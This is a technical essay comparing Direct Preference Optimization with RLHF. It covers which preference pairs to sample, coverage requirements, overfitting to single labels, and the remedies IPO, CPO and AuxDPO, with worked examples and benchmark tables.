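Liu and colleagues worry about a mismatch that statisticians call covariate shift. The inputs in the training data follow one distribution and the inputs on which accuracy matters follow another, but the same rule links inputs to outcomes in both. In DPO, the input is a prompt with two responses and the outcome is the label. Liu and colleagues think the inputs on which accuracy matters are pairs drawn from π*.

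Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) consider a similar objection in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. The average loss on the training inputs is a biased estimate of the average loss on the target inputs, so minimising it seems wrong. A common correction is to weight each example by its input's frequency in the target distribution divided by its frequency in the training distribution.

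Ge and colleagues prove that the correction is unnecessary if the model family contains the true rule. With enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training inputs is then as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Their bound for the weighted version is never smaller than their bound for the unweighted one. The expected error is roughly proportional to

Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

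where n is the number of examples. The matrix I_S measures how much the training inputs reveal about each of the model's parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the target inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

One of their examples is logistic regression, the same kind of model as DPO's. They shift the target inputs by a distance r away from the training inputs, in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. With d parameters and n labels, the error is roughly proportional to (d + r²)/n. A bigger shift requires more labels for the same accuracy, but for any fixed shift the error goes to zero as n grows.

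This optimality is about making the best use of a given dataset, not about whether the developers collected the right pairs. The result also depends on the model family. Ge and colleagues show that when the family does not contain the true rule, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, while the weighted version finds the best fit to the target within the family. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to worry when the policy cannot represent π*, but this does not affect whether DPO is strictly maximum likelihood.

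### Which pairs give the most precise estimate?

The weaker claim, that pairs from π* make better use of a limited number of labels, is more plausible. The following table is calculated from the three-response example and does not come from a published source. It assumes 1,000 independent draws of two responses with β = 1, and one label for each draw in which the responses differ.

| Pair | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons with pairs from π_ref | Standard error | Comparisons with pairs from π* | Standard error |
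|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 300 | 0.13 | 105 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 200 | 0.22 | 189 | 0.22 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 120 | 0.21 | 309 | 0.13 |

The standard errors are for the log-odds of a preference, which equal the difference in reward. Each is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that the better response wins. They ignore indirect evidence from comparisons with the remaining response. The other 380 pairs drawn from π_ref and 397 from π* contain the same response twice, so they provide no information about differences in reward.

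Pairs from π* measure the gap between B and C more precisely than pairs from π_ref do, but the reverse is true for the gap between A and B. An error in the gap between B and C does more harm because those two responses make up 82% of the optimal policy's answers. Liu and colleagues' argument is right in that precision matters more for responses the final policy will often produce.

The expected shortfall shows how the two effects balance. It is the average amount by which the trained policy falls below π* on the RLHF objective. The derivation of π* showed that the shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from π*. For small errors, this is approximately the variance of the reward errors under π*, divided by 2β. The next table applies this approximation to the example, includes the indirect evidence, and assumes 1,000 labels on pairs of different responses.

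| Source of the pairs | Shortfall, β = 1 | Shortfall, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.00223 | 0.00260 |
| π* | 0.00191 | 0.00222 |
| Each pair equally often | 0.00187 | 0.00197 |

Pairs from π* reduce the shortfall by about 14% compared with pairs from π_ref, but comparing every pair equally often reduces it further. The shortfalls are all tiny compared with the 0.327 by which π* beats the reference policy when β is 1.

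The advantage of π* also depends on excluding draws that produce the same response twice. When β is 0.5, π* gives C a probability of 80%, and 669 of 1,000 draws are repeats. If those draws count towards the total, the shortfall is 0.0067 with pairs from π* and only 0.0042 with pairs from π_ref. Two long responses from a language model are rarely identical, but they may be close paraphrases, and a label comparing two paraphrases reveals little about other responses.

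Han and colleagues give the general theory. They consider any distribution D over pairs of responses to the same prompt and prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of the policy DPO learns is at most a constant times

Tr( I(θ*) · Σ_D† ) / n

The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Σ_D measures how well the pairs in D determine the policy's parameters, and I(θ*) measures how much an error in each parameter matters near π*. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible values of θ*, for any method that learns from the same comparisons. Both results assume that the policy family contains π* and that D covers every direction in which the parameters can vary.

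The formula has the same structure as the one for covariate shift. The optimal policy determines which errors matter, through I(θ*), but the pairs that best reduce those errors need not be sampled from it. The ideal D depends on the unknown θ*, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy's parameters instead when they choose pairs.

They tested this in simulations with known true rewards, comparing the ideal design, its practical substitute, uniform sampling over all pairs, and pairs drawn from the reference policy. The practical substitute did almost as well as the ideal. Uniform sampling improved with more labels but needed more of them. In the simulation with a fixed list of responses, pairs drawn from the reference policy did badly and hardly improved with more labels.

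Han and colleagues did not include pairs from π* in this comparison. But the rewards in that simulation differed little between responses, so unless β was very small, π* would have resembled the reference policy, and pairs from it would probably have done badly too. The reference policy in the simulation was heavily concentrated on a few responses, so most of its pairs would have repeatedly compared those few.

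The best pairs also depend on what a developer wants to improve. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) studies how fast DPO converges, and recommends pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the policy. Such pairs are not ideal for measuring rewards. In the example, a label on A and C, which differ by 2, carries only about half as much information about the size of their gap as a label on B and C, which differ by 1. Two samples from a concentrated π* will often both be good, so they are better suited to learning fine distinctions between good responses than to fast training.

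### Responses that rarely or never appear

As β falls, pairs drawn from π* become a poor way to learn about bad responses. With β = 0.2 in the example, π* gives C a probability of 0.990, B 0.010 and A about 0.0001. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from π*, about 980 would contain the same response twice. In roughly four out of five such datasets, A would not appear in any comparison. If the 1,000 pairs came from the reference policy instead, about 500 would compare A with a different response.

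The trained policy should almost never give response A, but DPO can learn this only from comparisons that A loses or by generalising from similar responses. If A is missing from the data, the loss does not determine its probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as a drawback of eliminating the partition function, and warns that the policy training finds may ignore the KL penalty.

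Sampling from π* also cannot make up for gaps in the reference policy, because π* never produces a response that has zero probability under π_ref. Rejection sampling only keeps or discards responses from the SFT model, so it cannot add new ones.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies what coverage DPO and RLHF each need. It assumes that π_ref generates the pairs and that the learned rewards are accurate on average over π_ref's responses, and asks how good the resulting policy is guaranteed to be. The second assumption is generous because it ignores the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

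For DPO, their answer involves global coverage. This condition requires a number C_glo such that no policy makes any response more than C_glo times as probable as the reference policy does:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

One possible policy always gives the response that is least likely under π_ref, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. In the three-response example, C_glo is 5. If a response has 100 words and the reference policy gives each word a probability of one half, C_glo is at least 10³⁰.

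Under global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the DPO policy is at most proportional to C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards under π_ref. Their proof depends on the error on pairs in which one response comes from π* and the other from the trained policy, and it bounds this error by using coverage to relate those pairs to the data. Pairs in which both responses come from π* would not be enough for this argument, because they might not include responses that the trained policy wrongly makes likely.

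Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which π_ref can produce. Suppose β is 1 and the implicit reward of each of those two responses is too low by 0.01. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but both probabilities are about 1% lower than they should be, and the missing 1% goes to the response that π_ref never produces. The KL divergence from π_ref is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

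The infinity comes from assuming that a response has exactly zero reference probability, but a language model normally assigns every response a nonzero probability. If the reference probability were 10⁻⁵⁰ instead, the misplaced 1% would add about 1.1 to the KL divergence. That is still a large increase for such a small error in the data, and the response might also be bad.

RLHF needs less. Song and colleagues replace global coverage with a local condition, which limits the probability ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This is enough for RLHF if the reward model's outputs never exceed some bound R′ in absolute value. The reference policy incurs no KL penalty and earns an average fitted reward of at least −R′, while no policy can earn more than R′. The policy that RLHF selects must score at least as well as the reference, so its penalty is at most 2R′,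 and

KL( π_RLHF ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R′ / β

The policy therefore cannot leave the region where the local condition applies. The shortfall has the same form as for DPO, but with a local constant that is at most C_glo and may be far smaller.

RLHF has this protection because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates. If the policy starts to produce a response that is very rare under π_ref, that response appears in the samples and the penalty lowers the score. DPO has no separate penalty, and β enters its loss only through the probability ratios of responses in the dataset, so a response outside the dataset can become more likely without increasing the loss.

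This separation is consistent with the lemma in *RLHF and IIA* that both methods return the same policy from the same data. If the labels carry no information about a response, many reward functions fit them equally well, and DPO has a matching policy for each. Bounding the reward model excludes the functions that give an unseen response a very large reward, but nothing in DPO excludes the matching policies. Song and colleagues admit that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could output arbitrarily large values. They consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning.

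The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the bound, and local coverage is not a weak condition. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can stay within a modest KL divergence of the reference and still make some response exponentially more likely. They conjecture that RLHF would have no useful guarantee if the data covered only the responses that π* produces. If they are right, matching the data to π* would not be enough even for RLHF, which has a weaker coverage requirement than DPO.

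Song and colleagues test the role of the penalty by adding it to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs, but also samples responses from the model during training and uses these unlabelled samples only to penalise KL divergence from the reference. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, HyPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49.0, against 69.0. HyPO used the same preference pairs as DPO, so the improvement cannot come from better pairs. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may also generalise better.

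Any dataset contains only a small fraction of the possible responses, so results in practice depend on how well a model generalises from the ones people compared. Song and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each response has a list of known features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A dataset can then omit the best response and still cover all the features that determine its reward. Song and colleagues show that DPO can raise the probability of that unseen response while lowering that of every response in the data.

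This kind of generalisation depends on a model that can represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* argues that global coverage is not sufficient when the model can't represent them. In its example, people compare three responses, and the policy has too few parameters to match all their preferences. If comparisons of one particular pair far outnumber the rest, DPO moves the policy in the right direction. With other proportions, it moves the policy in the wrong direction or not at all, even with unlimited labels.

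## What happens when each pair is labelled only once?

Even a model that can represent the true rewards has to learn them from labels, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The observed win rate of the chosen response is then 100%, whatever its true probability of being preferred. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe such all-or-nothing preferences as common in practice and argue that they make DPO overfit.

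### A loss with no minimum

Suppose that people would choose response y_w over y_l 80% of the time, and that the dataset contains one label, which favours y_w. Let h be the change that training has made to the log-ratio of the two responses:

h = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The DPO loss on this pair is −log σ(βh), which approaches zero as h rises but never reaches it. With many labels, the 20% that favour y_l would make h settle at log(0.8/0.2)/β, or 1.39/β. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as h goes to infinity, where the policy never answers y_l.

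β then has no effect on where training is heading. With unlimited labels, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the best h from 13.9 to 1.39. With one label the best h is infinite in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to certainty. They blame the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

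A few extra labels per pair help less than one might expect, because they often all agree. If the true probability of preferring one response is 80%, three labels all agree 52% of the time and five labels 33%.

Training pushes h towards infinity only slowly. The updates shrink in proportion to σ(−βh), so if plain gradient descent could move h freely, each increase of 1 in βh would eventually take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Developers who stop early therefore end up with a finite h, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits the damage. But h then depends on the learning rate and the length of the run as well as on people's preferences. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the unavoidable constraints on real training can obscure DPO's equivalence to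 RLHF with an optimal reward.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the overfitting in small simulations without a language model. One simulation had three responses and one label for each pair, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged on always giving the top-ranked response for every β they tried.

A larger simulation had 1,000 responses that people liked equally, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 labels on random pairs, so the optimal policy was also uniform. By chance, roughly 230 responses would appear in the data and lose every time, and about as many would win every time. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the responses that had always won and, at low β, pushed the probability of some losers down to about e⁻⁵⁷. Raising β did little to make the policy more uniform. In a version with 100 responses, DPO did approach the uniform policy as the number of labels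 grew, so the problem was caused by the small sample rather than the target.

### When does a finite estimate exist?

Statisticians met this problem when ranking sports teams, long before language models. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) restate Ford's condition for a finite estimate as the requirement that the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game against the other. If a prompt has two responses and one label, the winner forms one group and the loser the other, so the condition fails.

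Butler and Whelan also describe the estimated probabilities when the condition fails, using chains of victories such as A beating B and B beating C. If chains lead in both directions between two teams, the estimated probability that one beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead in only one direction, the estimated probability that the team at the start of the chain wins is exactly 1. If no chain connects the teams, any value fits the data, which is the same problem as with uncovered responses.

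Bong and Rinaldo note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that nobody can check Ford's condition until the results are in. However, we can calculate how likely it is to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* uses a simpler condition, that each item in every compared pair beats the other at least once. This guarantees Ford's condition when the comparisons link all the items. For a single pair in which the better response wins 73.1% of the time, the chance that each response wins at least once is zero with one label, 39% with two, 79% with five and 96% with ten.

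Developers don't necessarily need ten labels for every pair. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which usually works well with one outcome per input because many inputs share the same few parameters. Suppose that 1,000 prompts differ only in a person's name, and each has one label on an equivalent pair of responses. About 731 labels favour one response and 269 favour the other. If the model treats all the prompts alike, the loss is lowest at h = 1/β, just as it would be with 1,000 labels on one pair. If the model can memorise each label separately, h goes to plus or minus infinity on every prompt, depending on the label.

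The damage from single labels therefore depends on how much a model memorises instead of generalising. Large language models have enough parameters to memorise a lot, but may not do so in a short training run.

### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. In their family of objectives, DPO corresponds to using the log-odds that a response is preferred to one drawn from a fixed policy. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

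Like DPO, IPO needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

L_IPO(θ) = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ]

The target is 1/(2β) because each label enters the loss twice, once as a win for y_w with a target of 1/β and once as a defeat for y_l with a target of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these targets. The loss rises again if h goes past that point, whereas the DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as h grows.

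β now controls how far the policy moves. At β = 1, IPO aims to multiply the odds of y_w against y_l by 1.65, and at β = 0.1 by 148. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy treats them equally, and people always prefer the first. IPO gives the first response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, where DPO gives it 100% at both.

The drawback is that IPO no longer converges to π*. With unlimited labels on the same two responses and a true preference of 73.1%, IPO converges to h = 0.231/β, while DPO and RLHF converge to 1/β. IPO therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, even when there are enough labels to estimate the preference accurately.

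Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work. Yang and colleagues included IPO when they compared ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges answers to realistic queries. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length, IPO had a win rate of 20.4% and DPO 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, IPO had 26.9% and DPO 28.9%, with overlapping intervals. One comparison with one model isn't conclusive, but it provides no evidence that overfitting to single labels limited DPO's performance.

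### Does a separate reward model protect RLHF?

RLHF has the same problem in theory. If a pair has only one label, the reward model's loss on it is −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), which also keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is still safer in practice, because developers never fit the reward model so closely that its rewards become infinite. The reward model underfits, partly because developers regularise it with penalties or limits that keep its outputs moderate. Because the rewards are finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. If the reward model gives a gap of 2 on a pair, the optimal policy for that reward has h = 20 at β = 0.1 and h = 2 at β = 1. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model to regularise.

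The explanation is plausible, but the effect it describes comes from stopping early, not from the reward model. A DPO run that stops when the implicit reward gap reaches 2 has the same h on that pair. The advantage of two stages is that developers can freeze the reward model once it is good enough, then train the policy for as long as they like, or try several values of β, without making the rewards more extreme. In DPO, every further step of training the policy also fits the reward further.

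The simulations by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO with IPO and not with RLHF, so they don't test this explanation.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang and colleagues locate the break between DPO and RLHF elsewhere, in the quality of the reference policy. They write δ for the log-ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one. For the optimal policy, this is

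δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

where δ_ref is the log-ratio under the reference policy and Δr is the difference between the two true rewards. Their theorem, that the two methods are equivalent only if π* favours the preferred response in every pair, then becomes a condition on the reference policy:

δ_ref > −Δr/β

For pairs that fail the condition, Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies with δ_ref < δ < 0. Such a policy favours the preferred response more than the reference policy does, but still gives it a lower probability than the rejected one. DPO can lower its loss by entering this space. They argue that it may then get stuck there, because the size of each update is proportional to σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), which shrinks as δ rises towards zero.

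#### A worked example

This example tests the theorem on one pair and is not from a published source. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, the true reward gap is 1, and β is 1. Then δ_ref is log(0.01/0.10), or −2.30, which is below −1, so the pair fails the condition. The optimal policy has δ* = −1.30, so it makes the rejected response about 3.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

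With a reward gap of 1, people choose the higher-reward response 73.1% of the time. The table gives the DPO loss for four policies, first averaged over unlimited labels in that proportion and then for a single label favouring the higher-reward response.

| Policy | δ | Loss with unlimited labels | Loss with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.30 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Optimal policy π* | −1.30 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
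| Both responses equally likely | 0 | 0.715 | 0.095 |
| Preferred response 10 times as likely | 2.30 | 1.248 | 0.010 |

With unlimited labels, the loss is again lowest at π*, and making the two responses equally likely would be worse than not training. When δ* is negative, π* is in the undesirable solution space, so DPO and RLHF both stop there.

With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows towards infinity, so DPO does not stop at π*. But a reward model fitted to the same label would also have an infinite reward gap, and RLHF with that reward would push the policy to the same limit. The methods have different optima only if RLHF gets the true reward and DPO gets a single label, which isn't a comparison on equal terms.

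The divergence also does not depend on the condition. If we swap the reference probabilities, the preferred response has 0.10 and the rejected one 0.01. The condition then holds by a wide margin and δ* is 3.30, but the single-label loss at π* is still 0.313 and still falls as δ rises above δ*.

#### The authors' answer

Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede in a clarification that DPO's substitution works without the condition, but say the two objectives are equivalent only if the condition holds. Their reason is that the DPO loss always pushes δ upwards and has its optimum at infinity, whereas RLHF's optimum is at δ*.

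That accurately describes a pair with one label, which is the usual case. A developer who trains DPO to convergence on such data, with a model that can memorise the labels, won't get π*. But the same is true of pairs that satisfy the condition, so the clarification supports the warning about single labels, not the theorem about reference policies.

The half of the proof that shows the condition is sufficient uses the full preference probabilities, under which π* minimises the DPO loss, but the half that shows it is necessary counts only labels for the preferred response.

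Other parts of the paper rely on repeated labels. Yang and colleagues assume that the observed preference frequencies approach the true ones as the data grow, which can't happen for a pair with only one label. In the proof of a later guarantee, they also write DPO's optimal log-ratio as δ_ref + Δr/β, even for pairs that fail the condition. This is the formula for δ*, so the proof assumes an equivalence that contradicts the theorem.

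They also argue that RLHF's trade-off, which they defend as optimal, is visible, so developers can respond by changing β or improving the reward model. DPO, they say, pursues a different objective, and its loss curve doesn't show this. They are right about the loss curve, since the loss falls while the policy still favours the rejected response. But developers can change β in DPO too, and DPO already computes the probabilities they would need to track δ during training.

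The claim that DPO gets stuck is also hard to reconcile with the claim that its optimum is at infinity. In the worked example, the factor σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)) that scales each update is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at π* and 0.09 when the responses are equally likely. With one label, the updates are slow but never stop, so a long enough run would take the policy out of the undesirable space.

### Constrained preference optimisation

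Whatever the status of the theorem, a developer may reasonably want a policy that favours the preferred response even when the reference policy strongly disfavours it. Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective for this purpose:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E[ δ_π ]

The last average is over the preference pairs, and γ sets how strongly the objective favours a higher log-ratio. From this they derive constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts a margin m from the quantity inside DPO's σ:

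L_CPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( βh − m ) ], where m = γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

The margin uses the reference policy's probabilities because the exact version would need the optimal policy's, which are unknown. With unlimited labels, CPO converges to a log-ratio m/β higher than DPO's. In the worked example, m is 110γ, so the two responses are equally likely at γ = 0.0118, and any larger value makes the preferred response more likely.

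IPO stops the policy from moving too far, while CPO makes it move further than DPO does. CPO makes the updates larger at any finite h, but it does not fix the problem with single labels, because its loss, −log σ(βh − m), like DPO's, keeps falling as h goes to infinity.

The formula for the margin is also hard to apply to long responses. For the earlier example of a 100-word response, 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰. With γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the margin would be more than 10²⁹. Every update would then have full strength no matter what the policy had learned, so the implementation presumably rescales the margin. Yang and colleagues also describe a simpler version with the same margin for every pair.

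They also propose a stricter variant, E-CPOC, which requires δ to exceed a chosen minimum on every pair. They support it with theory and leave experimental validation to future work.

### How strong is the evidence?

Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs when they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset derived from UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives on nearly half the data.

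The figure depends heavily on the length of the responses and the scale of the rewards. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its words, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities. Across the dataset, δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7. If each word lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average, a 93-word difference in length would produce a gap of that size. A reference policy can therefore give a short, poor answer a higher probability than a long, good one without being badly aligned in any ordinary sense.

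The reward term Δr/β averaged only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the better response 50.5% of the time. Either the labels were nearly random or, more likely, the reward scores weren't on the Bradley–Terry scale, in which case comparing them with δ_ref provides little evidence about π*.

The main benchmark results favour CPO, by varying amounts:

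| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | 90% interval for Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.47% | 19.2% | 17.8–20.7% |
| DPO | 25.09% | 28.9% | 27.2–30.4% |
| SimPO | 25.91% | 30.0% | 27.3–32.3% |
| CPO | 26.57% | 32.6% | 30.7–35.0% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy. On Arena-Hard, CPO's interval overlaps SimPO's and nearly overlaps DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO and DPO differ by 1.5 percentage points.

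In a more direct experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from a fraction R of the dataset, used the result as the reference policy, and trained DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs.

| R | Pairs failing the condition | DPO, length-controlled | CPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
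| 0.3 | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO's lead of 8 to 12 points is large and good evidence that CPO recovers better from a poor starting model. The worsened reference at R = 0.2 still lowered CPO's score by more than 6 points, from 33.97% with the ordinary reference policy. These scores come from a newer judge, GPT-4.1, because the original judge was no longer available. DPO's earlier score of 25.09% came from the original judge, so it can't be compared with the 17.23% here.

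During these runs, the share of pairs in the undesirable space first rose and then fell. It fell quickly under CPO, while under DPO many pairs remained just below δ = 0. This supports the claim that DPO's updates become too weak to move such pairs above zero within a normal run. It also means that DPO stopped far short of the infinite optimum that the authors' clarification relies on.

Yang and colleagues also tried DPO with every negative δ_ref replaced by zero, which removes the negative targets they consider the root of the problem. This scored 23.86% under GPT-4.1, about 10 points below CPO. They take the gap as evidence that CPO's margin does more than prevent negative targets, but it also suggests that most of CPO's benefit comes from something other than repairing the failed condition.

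None of the methods in their main comparison trains a policy by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, so the experiments can show that CPO improves on DPO but not that RLHF would have avoided the problem. With the same poor reference policy and the same β, RLHF would have incurred the same KL penalty for moving away from that policy.

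## What if the model or the preference assumption is wrong?

If the derivation's assumptions hold, the source of the pairs affects only how many labels DPO needs. But the policy can rarely represent π* exactly, and people's preferences rarely follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When either assumption fails, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the policy fits every comparison. The pair distribution then affects which policy DPO learns, even with unlimited labels.

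### The nearest fit depends on the pairs

DPO reaches π* from any pair distribution that links the responses because π* predicts the right probability on every pair, so there is nothing to trade off. A policy that cannot do this has to accept errors on some pairs in exchange for accuracy on others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO with unlimited labels picks the θ that minimises

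Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p*(y, y′) ‖ p_θ(y, y′) )

The sum runs over all pairs, n(y, y′) is how often people compare y with y′, p* is the true probability that they prefer y, and p_θ is the probability predicted by the policy's implicit rewards.

The paper's example has one prompt and three responses, which we can call best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter:

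π_θ(best) = e^(−θ)/Z, π_θ(middle) = e^θ/Z, π_θ(worst) = 1/Z

A negative θ moves probability from the middle response to the best one, and a positive θ does the opposite. The worst response's probability always falls between the other two, so no θ can reproduce π*, which with β = 1 gives the best response 0.665, the middle one 0.245 and the worst 0.090.

Each pair of responses is fitted by a different value of θ. The policy's implicit reward for the middle response exceeds that for the worst by βθ. The true gap is 1, so θ = 1/β fits comparisons of these two responses. By the same calculation, θ = −0.5/β fits comparisons of the best response with the middle one, and θ = −2/β fits comparisons of the best with the worst. DPO's solution is a compromise between these values, weighted by how common the pairs are.

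The next table shows values calculated from this example with β = 1, which do not appear in the paper. The last column is the RLHF objective, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 2.167 | 2.109 |
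| DPO, both responses from π* | 0.525 | 0.174 | 0.302 | 2.223 | 2.128 |
| DPO, 80% middle–worst, 10% each other pair | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.323 | 1.913 | 1.881 |
| DPO, almost all middle–worst | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.845 | 1.579 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 2.418 | 2.154 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, DPO makes the best response less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever comparisons between the middle and worst responses make up more than about 65% of the data. At that threshold, DPO leaves the policy unchanged. RLHF with the true reward can't score below the reference policy on its own objective, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and scores 2.

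Global coverage doesn't prevent the reversal. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely, and C_glo is only 3. Coverage ensures that the data can contain every response, but the reversal comes from the proportions in the data.

### Does this support sampling from π*?

This partly supports Liu and colleagues, because DPO now moves the policy in the wrong direction with some sources of responses. For example, this happens when a weak SFT model generates both responses in a pair independently, produces the best response less than about 12% of the time, and produces the other two equally often. Pairs sampled from π* avoid this problem, and in the table they also do slightly better than pairs sampled in equal proportions.

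But π* is not the ideal source, because its pairs contain too few comparisons of best with worst. These make up only about 24% of its pairs of different responses, while a dataset with two of them for every comparison of best with middle would take DPO almost exactly to the RLHF policy. Pairs drawn from the RLHF policy in the last row would bring the objective to 2.154, the same as RLHF to three decimal places. When the model can represent only some policies, responses from the best of those may therefore be more useful than responses from π*, although that policy isn't available in advance either.

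### AuxDPO

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes changing the loss while keeping the same preference pairs. The fix relies on the fact that, when the policy class is limited, many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. In the example, changing θ moves probability between the best and middle responses and, close to the reference policy, hardly changes the probability of the worst. Adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle responses therefore barely changes the θ that RLHF finds.

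The proposed method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. It allows only adjustments that would not change where RLHF goes, which for a single prompt means

Σ_y π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) = 0, with the gradient taken at the reference policy

In the example, δ can be 2.5 for the best and middle responses and 1 for the worst. Subtracting these from the true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 leaves 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the one-parameter policy can represent exactly. Minimizing the loss then fits every pair at once, so θ is −0.5/β whatever the proportions of the pairs, as long as they link all three responses.

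AuxDPO matches RLHF only when β is large enough to keep the best policy close to the reference. At β = 1, it stops at θ = −0.5, whereas the RLHF optimum is close to −1. AuxDPO's objective is 2.121, better than DPO with equal proportions but slightly worse than DPO with pairs from π*. Developers often use a β of about 0.1, where the approximation may be much worse.

AuxDPO nonetheless did better in the experiments. In the harder setting, the models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on items built from two other datasets, RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. A model passed an item if it scored the correct or preferred response higher than the alternative. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model.

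| Model | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% | +8.2% | +14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% | +6.3% | +12.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% | +11.3% | +22.2% |

IPO beat AuxDPO in one of these six comparisons, with a gain of 14.6% for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro. When Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, DPO raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%.

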